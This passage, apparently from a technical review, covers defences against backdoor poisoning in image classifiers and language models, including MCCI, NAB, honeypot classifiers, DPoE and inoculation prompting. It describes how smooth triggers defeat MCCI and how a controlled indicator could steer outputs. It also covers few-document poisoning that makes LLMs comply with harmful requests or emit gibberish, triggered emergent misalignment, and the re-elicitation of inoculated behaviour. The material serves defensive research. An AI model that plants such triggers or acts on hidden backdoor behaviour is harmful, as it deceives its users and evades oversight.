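An attacker who knows about MCCI might avoid high frequencies. Hu and colleagues first tried blurring the poisoned images with three standard filters. Attack success stayed at about 5% or less, and recovery was between 63% and 76%. This was a weak attack on MCCI because the clean images remained sharp, and an unusual lack of high frequencies can identify a poisoned image just as well as an excess.

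They then used the smooth trigger designed by Zeng and colleagues. To make it, the attacker starts with a blank pattern and a pretrained classifier. For each image that the classifier does not yet assign to the target class, the attacker finds the pixel changes that would best push it toward that class, removes their high frequencies and adds the rest to the pattern. After many rounds, this produces a smooth pattern that classifiers respond to strongly. In the original tests on CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was 97.25%, compared with an average of 75.54% for ordinary patterns with their high frequencies removed.

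Against MCCI, the smooth trigger succeeded 99.34% of the time, whichever clean spectrum the defender used. Recovery was 10.00%, no better than for a fully backdoored model. Clean accuracy was still above 84%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the failure.

The spectrum still contained the trigger, because the transform loses no information. After Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned their detector on images with smooth triggers, it distinguished them from clean images with 82.49% accuracy. MCCI probably failed because the main network learned the trigger as well. The attacker builds the trigger from an image classifier's responses, and in the original tests the attack succeeded about 95% of the time after one epoch, when training accuracy was still below 30%. If the main network learns the trigger this quickly, the small network has little time to learn it first.

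Hu and colleagues repaired the damage by fine-tuning the model for ten epochs on 25 clean images. Attack success fell to 6.45% with the average spectrum and 9.01% with the single one, and recovery rose to about 75% with both. They drew the 25 images at random from the training set. If 10% of that set is poisoned, there is only about a 7% chance that 25 random images are all clean, so a real defender would have to check them. They also did not fine-tune an undefended model in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the repair is due to MCCI.

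### Planting a second backdoor

The defender can also add an indicator to the image itself. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, plant a second, harmless backdoor that cancels the attacker's. They call it a non-adversarial backdoor (NAB). It works as follows:

1. A detector isolates the 5% of training images that look most suspicious, for example by ABL's method of finding unusually low losses.
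2. A second model gives each of these images a pseudolabel.
3. If the pseudolabel differs from the stored label, the defender replaces the label and adds a stamp, a black square of 2 by 2 pixels in the top left corner.
4. The defender trains a network in the ordinary way.
5. At prediction time, the defender stamps every input.

Suppose the detector finds 2,500 of the 5,000 patched images and the second model labels them correctly. The training set then contains these examples:

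| | No stamp | Stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Patched cat | labelled "ship" | labelled "cat" |
| Ordinary cat | labelled "cat" | no examples |

MCCI trains without any patched cats labelled "cat", which is the basis of the positivity objection. NAB uses pseudolabels to supply such examples. The network must still generalise to stamps on ordinary cats, but this is easier because the stamp appears with many labels and is not associated with any particular one.

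On CIFAR-10, NAB reduced average attack success across five attacks from 99.45% to 0.52%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.02% to 92.44%. But the network needs enough stamped examples. Against an attack that gives each image its own trigger, at a 10% poisoning rate, isolating 1% of the dataset as suspect left attack success at 53.71%, while isolating 5% reduced it to 0.46%.

How well NAB recovers correct labels depends on the accuracy of its pseudolabels. On Tiny ImageNet, a model trained on the verified images gave the right label to only 39–47% of the detected images, yet the attack success rate under NAB averaged 0.87%. Wrong labels can suppress the attack as well as right ones, but they also train the network to give wrong answers.

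Against clean-label attacks, NAB instead needs wrong pseudolabels, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If the second model correctly labels a patched ship as "ship", the label does not change and NAB does not stamp the image. With perfect pseudolabels, NAB would stamp none of the poisoned images and could not learn to cancel the trigger.

### NAB and MCCI compared

Liu and colleagues report a mean recovery of 72.95% for NAB on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.86% for ABL. Hu and colleagues got much better results when they ran NAB themselves.

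| Attack | NAB, Liu and colleagues | NAB, Hu and colleagues | MCCI, average spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.10% | 87.20% | 85.64% |
| Blend | 72.47% | 84.84% | 80.05% |
| WaNet | 79.51% | 86.39% | 75.98% |

Better pseudolabels could explain the difference between the first two columns. Liu and colleagues generated their pseudolabels with a model trained on verified images equal in number to 5% of the training set, and they attribute the low recovery to that model's mistakes. Hu and colleagues say NAB relies on an "advanced predictor" but do not specify which one they used.

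In Hu and colleagues' comparison, NAB recovered more labels than MCCI under all three attacks and had higher clean accuracy. WaNet succeeded less often against NAB than against MCCI (1.43% compared with 15.54%), but Blend succeeded more often (11.10% compared with 1.94%). Hu and colleagues argue that NAB needs a detector and a model that can identify the original labels, neither of which their defender has.

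The objection is only partly right, because NAB can also get pseudolabels without verified data, by comparing each image's self-supervised features with class averages. Liu and colleagues tested this version against four attacks and measured an average clean accuracy of 93.63% and an average attack success of 0.67%. Both methods can therefore start with only the poisoned dataset, though MCCI also needs a clean image at prediction time. Hu and colleagues' stronger argument is that detection and relabelling would take a lot of computation for a model trained on hundreds of millions of images.

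NAB fails if the detector finds too few poisoned images, and it recovers the wrong labels if the second model makes mistakes. MCCI needs neither the detector nor the second model, but it fails if the main network learns the trigger.

NAB can also warn of an attack. The defender classifies each input with and without the stamp and rejects it if the answers differ. This rejected 94.37% of triggered images and 3.39% of clean ones. Liu and colleagues count a triggered image as a success if the model rejects it or classifies it correctly, which gives a success rate of 99.39%. Because 94.37% were rejected, only about 5% of triggered images received a correct label. A defender who wants labels could keep the stamped answer and treat the disagreement as a warning. MCCI could probably provide a similar warning by comparing the answers it gives using the image's own spectrum and using a clean one.

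*Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, by Wei, Zha and Wu, also plants a backdoor for defence. Zhu and colleagues tested this method with a trusted 10% of the training data and found an average attack success rate of 1.16% on CIFAR-10. Under the BadNets attack, clean accuracy was 81.60%, almost nine points lower than without a defence.

### What the indicator protects

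Hu and colleagues claim in their abstract that including both images and attack indicators "preserves the model's integrity". Integrity here means that a trigger does not change the model's answer. MCCI can provide this, but only under several conditions that the claim omits.

With the spectrum fixed at s₀, the prediction is C[m(x), a(s₀)]. A trigger in the image can then affect the answer only through the main network's features, m(x). The swap blocks the other route completely, whatever the small network has learned. Integrity therefore requires all of the following:

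- The main network must not have learned the trigger. The smooth trigger violates this condition.
- The final layer must handle a patched image with a clean spectrum sensibly, although it never saw this combination in training. The low recovery under ISSBA on the ImageNet subset may be a failure of this kind.
- The substitute spectrum must come from a clean image.
- The defender must make the swap for every input, and nobody else may be able to undo or change it.

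The last condition makes an accurate indicator dangerous once the model is deployed. Suppose a company installs MCCI but calculates each spectrum from the incoming image, as in training. If the image is a cat with the trigger patch, the spectrum correctly shows the patch and the model classifies the cat as "ship". The model still contains the backdoor, and the defender avoids triggering it only by supplying a false indicator.

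Someone who controls the indicator has more power than an ordinary attacker because they would not need to alter the image. Under most of the attacks tested, a poisoned spectrum made the model assign the target label to nearly all clean images. Permanently replacing the stored clean spectrum would soon attract attention because almost every answer would be the same, but replacing it only for chosen requests would be harder to notice. Anyone with a copy of the full model and a poisoned spectrum can do the same.

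NAB has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues state that it suppresses the attacker's backdoor without removing it, so an image with the attacker's patch will probably still get the target label if it reaches the model without a stamp. An attacker who knew the stamp in advance could also include it in the poisoned training images. Choosing a random stamp after collecting the data would make this harder. An indicator written as text in a language model's prompt could have the same problem if other people can write it too.

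For MCCI, the simplest protection is to use the version that discards the small network after training. Its mean recovery on CIFAR-10 was less than a point below the full model's, and it leaves no indicator for anyone to control. This version still depends on the main network not having learned the trigger, and Hu and colleagues did not test it against the smooth trigger.

A defender with a small clean dataset can also try to remove what the main network has learned. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, simulate the trigger's effect inside a trained model. For each class k, they look for the smallest shift s in the features that would make the model assign every clean image to that class:

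minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0

The condition must hold for every clean image i and every other class j. Here hᵢ is the image's features and w_k is the final layer's weights for class k. An unusually small shift suggests that k is the target label, because a backdoor makes that class easier to reach. The method then fine-tunes the model to label clean images correctly even with the shift added. A clean cat image shifted towards "ship" keeps the training label "cat", so the method trains the model directly to recover correct labels and needs no indicator afterwards.

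## Restoring the right answer in language models

In image classification, the original label comes from a fixed list. A language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative also has such a list, but a chatbot doesn't. Its right response to a triggered request may be a refusal, or an answer that can be correctly worded in many ways.

### Measuring recovery when the output is text

Many text experiments use only two classes, which makes recovery easy to calculate. If the target label is "positive", a triggered negative review gets either the attacker's label or the correct one. Over the negative reviews, therefore,

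recovery rate = 100% − attack success rate

A model that labelled every review "negative" would also score 100%, so researchers need to compare this figure with accuracy on untriggered reviews of each class. The equation fails with three or more classes because other wrong labels are possible.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. For this attack, the recovery rate is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model refuses. A model that refuses everything would score 100%, so the test should also include harmless requests with the trigger.

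For longer text, they used an attack that makes a model produce gibberish after the trigger, and measured perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(wₜ | earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability a language model gives each one. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A defence that brings perplexity back to normal has made the text fluent again, but the answer may still be false.

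Measuring recovery of whole answers requires a judge, either a person or another model, to decide whether each answer is correct. If the true recovery rate is r, and the judge accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the measured rate is

r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a

With a = 10%, a defence that recovers no correct answers appears to recover 10% of them. Scoring the probability of one reference answer, as in the BLIP test of MCCI, removes the need for a judge but gives lower scores to correct answers that are worded differently.

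### A few hundred documents are enough

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

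They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with triggered harmful requests. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

A filter therefore has to limit the number of poisoned documents that remain, not just their share. If 100 remaining documents are harmless, the filter must catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents but 96% of 2,500. Some false alarms are acceptable, because deleting 0.1% of a huge collection of web text does little damage. Repairing the poisoned documents would also achieve little, since a page of random tokens has no correct version to recover, so recovery has to target the model's behaviour instead.

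Further training on clean text may help restore the right answer. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues made a partly trained model switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, which slowly reduced the attack's success. The size of the reduction depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant.

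### Correcting instructions and preferences

Correction makes more sense for fine-tuning data, where each example has a definite purpose. In the attack on Llama, a poisoned example contains a harmful request, the trigger and a harmful answer. Replacing the answer with a refusal would correct the example and teach the model to refuse even when the trigger is present. *BYORn* corrects examples in the same way for models that write about images.

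Attackers can also poison preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. If an attacker has moved the mark to the other answer, moving it back restores the original label exactly, and no one has to write a new answer.

Such corrections may need to reach most of the poisoned examples. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested an attack that leaves the correct label on half of the triggered texts. Without a defence, it still succeeded 93.89% of the time in a two-class task. A repair that corrects half of the poisoned labels would produce a similar dataset. The earlier estimate for images, that a network's response roughly follows the share of false labels, would greatly underestimate the attack's success here.

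### A honeypot in the lower layers

Tang and colleagues propose a defence that adds a small "honeypot" classifier to a pretrained language model during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, without correcting any labels. The honeypot uses only the features from the model's first layer, which contain enough information about words and phrases to recognise an inserted word such as "bb", but too little about overall meaning to judge a film review.

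The honeypot trains with a loss that favours easy examples:

L = (1 − p^q) / q

The loss multiplies the usual training signal by p^q, where p is the probability the honeypot assigns to the stored label. With the paper's setting of q = 0.5, an example with p = 81% keeps 90% of its signal, and one with p = 9% keeps 30%. Because the honeypot learns the triggered texts first, this weighting concentrates its training on them.

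The defence then calculates a weight for each text:

W = honeypot's loss on the text / main classifier's average recent loss

The main classifier ignores a text if W, the text's honeypot loss divided by the average loss, is below 0.1. If the average loss is 0.5, a triggered text with a honeypot loss of 0.01 has W = 0.02 and is ignored, while a clean text with a loss of 0.6 has W = 1.2 and is kept. This resembles the weighting in CBD, but the honeypot is confined to the lowest layer.

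Pretrained language models usually learn the task before the trigger, but ABL relies on the opposite order. When Tang and colleagues adapted ABL to text, at most 15.6% of the examples it isolated were poisoned, and attack success stayed between 67% and 91%.

The honeypot did much better on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The table gives results for RoBERTa-base, a common pretrained model. Without a defence, all four attacks on this model succeeded 100% of the time. The last column comes from the two-class formula.

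| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Implied recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 93.71% | 6.56% | 93.44% |
| Inserted sentence | 92.39% | 7.71% | 92.29% |
| Biblical style | 93.15% | 20.87% | 79.13% |
| Sentence structure | 93.34% | 22.90% | 77.10% |

As with the image results, the low attack success rates suggest that the test excluded texts already in the target class, as the formula requires.

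The honeypot must learn the trigger before the main classifier starts training. On SST-2, 400 preparatory steps reduced the inserted-word attack's success rate to 8.64%, but 200 steps left it at 100%. The defence only stops the model from learning the wrong answer, and recovering the right one depends on what the model learns from clean texts.

### Multiplying two predictions

Instead of ignoring suspicious texts, a defence can let a second model account for their labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, do this with a "denoised product of experts" (DPoE). They train a main model together with a shallow one, built from the first few layers of the same network, and combine their predictions p and b:

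p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

The constant β sets how much the shallow model contributes to p̂. Training compares p̂ with the stored label, but only the main model makes predictions afterward.

Suppose a world-news article contains the trigger and has the false label "Sports". The shallow model has learned the trigger and gives "Sports" 97% and three other topics 1% each. The main model gives "World" 70% and the other topics 10% each. With β = 1, the combined probability of "Sports" is

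0.1 × 0.97 / (0.1 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 92%

As in MCCI, this weakens the training signal towards "Sports", here from 0.90 for the main model alone to about 0.08 for the combination. The false label therefore has little influence on the main model, but the example doesn't train it to predict "World" either.

The "denoised" part tries to limit the remaining damage from false labels, for example by softening all labels slightly or giving less weight to texts on which the shallow model is confident. It doesn't infer the original labels.

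Liu and colleagues also tested a model trained on clean data, which helps separate the backdoor's effect from ordinary mistakes. On SST-2, this model gave the target label to 25.22% of texts with the sentence-structure trigger. Tang and colleagues' honeypot reduced attack success to 29.00% on the same type of model, BERT-base. If the two sets of triggered texts are similar, most of the remaining errors come from the awkward rewriting that adds the trigger rather than from the backdoor.

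Very low attack success is harder to interpret. On OffensEval, a set of tweets labeled offensive or inoffensive, DPoE reduced the success of the sentence-structure attack on Llama-2-7B from 98.71% to 0.00%. The formula then implies 100% recovery, although accuracy on clean tweets was only 80.44%. The model may give the target label too rarely, with or without a trigger. Measuring clean accuracy separately for each class would test this.

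With four classes, even this indirect estimate of recovery is impossible, because a triggered article that isn't assigned the attacker's target topic may still be assigned another wrong one. On AG News, whose articles fall into four topics, DPoE with softened labels reduced attack success for the same trigger from 99.84% to 0.05%. That is below the 5.23% for a model trained on clean data, but clean accuracy was also more than four points lower.

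### The front-door formula

*Causality Based Front-Door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Liu, Xu, Hou and Yu cited in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), takes its name from another formula in causal inference. The backdoor adjustment requires a measurement of the confounder, here the attack. The front-door adjustment instead requires an intermediate variable m that carries the entire effect of the text x on the label y:

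P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) · Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) · P(x′)

For text, m could be a paraphrase that another model writes. The first factor is the probability of that paraphrase, and the inner sum predicts the label from the paraphrase, averaging over the texts x′ in the dataset. A meaningless word in the original can then affect the answer only if it affects the paraphrase.

A paraphrasing defence would aim to restore the right answer. If it faithfully paraphrases a negative review and removes the trigger, the model can classify the review by its meaning. However, a trigger hidden in the sentence structure might survive, and a careless paraphrase could change the review's meaning and therefore the correct answer.

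A faithful paraphraser also cannot satisfy the formula exactly, because it requires every text to have some chance of producing every paraphrase, and a complaint should never become praise. This is the same positivity problem as with the patched cats, so a practical defence has to approximate the formula.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The honeypot and DPoE use a separate component to absorb the trigger, while inoculation prompting uses a sentence of text. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they use the model. They suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change how the model behaves in general.

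In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on capitalised Spanish answers, with an instruction to respond in Spanish. When they tested the model without the instruction, 35% of its responses were in capitalised English under one ordinary prompt, and 75% were when the prompt also asked for concise answers. Without inoculation during training, the figures were 1% and 2%.

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can also make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. One backdoor experiment used 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the user's request and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. A model fine-tuned on this dataset shows emergent misalignment when the trigger is present.

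Tan and colleagues compared five instructions. Three described behaviour that depends on the trigger or on "an unusual token", and all three greatly reduced misaligned answers to triggered questions. One of these described the assistant as evil only when an unusual token appears and helpful otherwise, so the defender does not need to know the exact trigger or which examples are poisoned. The two instructions that did not mention a trigger, including one that simply called the assistant evil, were much less effective.

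They measured misalignment by collecting 100 answers to each of eight open questions. A judge model scored each answer's alignment out of 100, and answers below 50 counted as misaligned. They discarded very incoherent answers first, so a low misalignment rate shows that malicious answers became rare but doesn't show that the remaining answers were correct.

For code, the right answer is a secure program, and inoculation may not restore it. In a related experiment without a backdoor, the inoculation instruction targeted malice rather than coding errors. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code after the instruction was removed, although their answers on other subjects were mostly harmless.

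Side effects depend on the wording of the inoculation prompt. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened how well it learned to write in capital letters. On two general knowledge and reasoning tests, inoculated models did about as well as models fine-tuned without inoculation. They gave slightly more harmful responses on a test of refusals, but the difference was not statistically significant. A parallel paper by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes "overinoculation", in which an instruction that draws out too much of a trait can push the trained model in the opposite direction.

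### When the behaviour returns

Removing the instruction does not remove what the model has learned. Tan and colleagues found that other prompts could bring the misalignment back, including one that merely mentioned writing code. They conclude that a model may learn to show the behaviour only in certain contexts, which would make the instruction a new trigger.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, tested this on a dataset that makes a model adopt Hitler's persona when a prompt asks for a distinctive format. With the inoculation instruction present, the trained model identified itself as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% in the original, unconditional case. Misaligned answers rose much less, to 13%. Two inoculation instructions gave very different results, so the paper presents these figures as examples of what can happen.

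A prompt can bring back the bad behaviour without repeating the original instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token to mark bad behaviour during a training stage before the final fine-tuning. Misalignment on questions similar to the training data was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, but rose to 0.38 when the prompt included the related word "sandbox", 0.43 with "simulation" and 0.51 with "quarantine". Even negating the instruction often failed to prevent the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains this by showing that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when the model's internal activations are closer to those under the original instruction.

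Attempts to contain the behaviour have had mixed results. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) combined the instruction with a password during training. The correct password brought out more of the unwanted behaviour than any other password tested, but some appeared without a password. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses adapters, small sets of extra weights, and reports that substantially fewer prompts unexpectedly bring the behaviour back. A variant that retained more of the desired behaviour lost part of this advantage.

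### How an inoculation prompt differs from an attack indicator

Inoculation prompting and MCCI both give the model an extra input during training that helps to account for the bad data, then withdraw it. In MCCI, however, the input differs from one image to the next and can show which images carry a trigger. In Tan and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned and can give all of them the same instruction. A constant carries no information about which examples are poisoned:

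P(answer | request, constant instruction) = P(answer | request)

The instruction therefore cannot remove confounding the way the adjustment formula does. It works because the model already understands language. In the experiments on insecure code without a backdoor, instructions that did not describe the bad behaviour failed to prevent misalignment, even when their wording was similar to that of an instruction that worked.

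This prior knowledge also helps recovery. MCCI's main network must learn the correct label for a patched cat from clean images, whereas a pretrained chatbot could often answer the request correctly before it saw the poisoned data. If inoculation keeps fine-tuning from changing that behaviour, removing the instruction can restore the old answer without anyone supplying it.

Withdrawal is less complete for text, however, because an inoculated model, unlike MCCI, has no separate channel to close. A user can type words with much the same effect as the withdrawn instruction.
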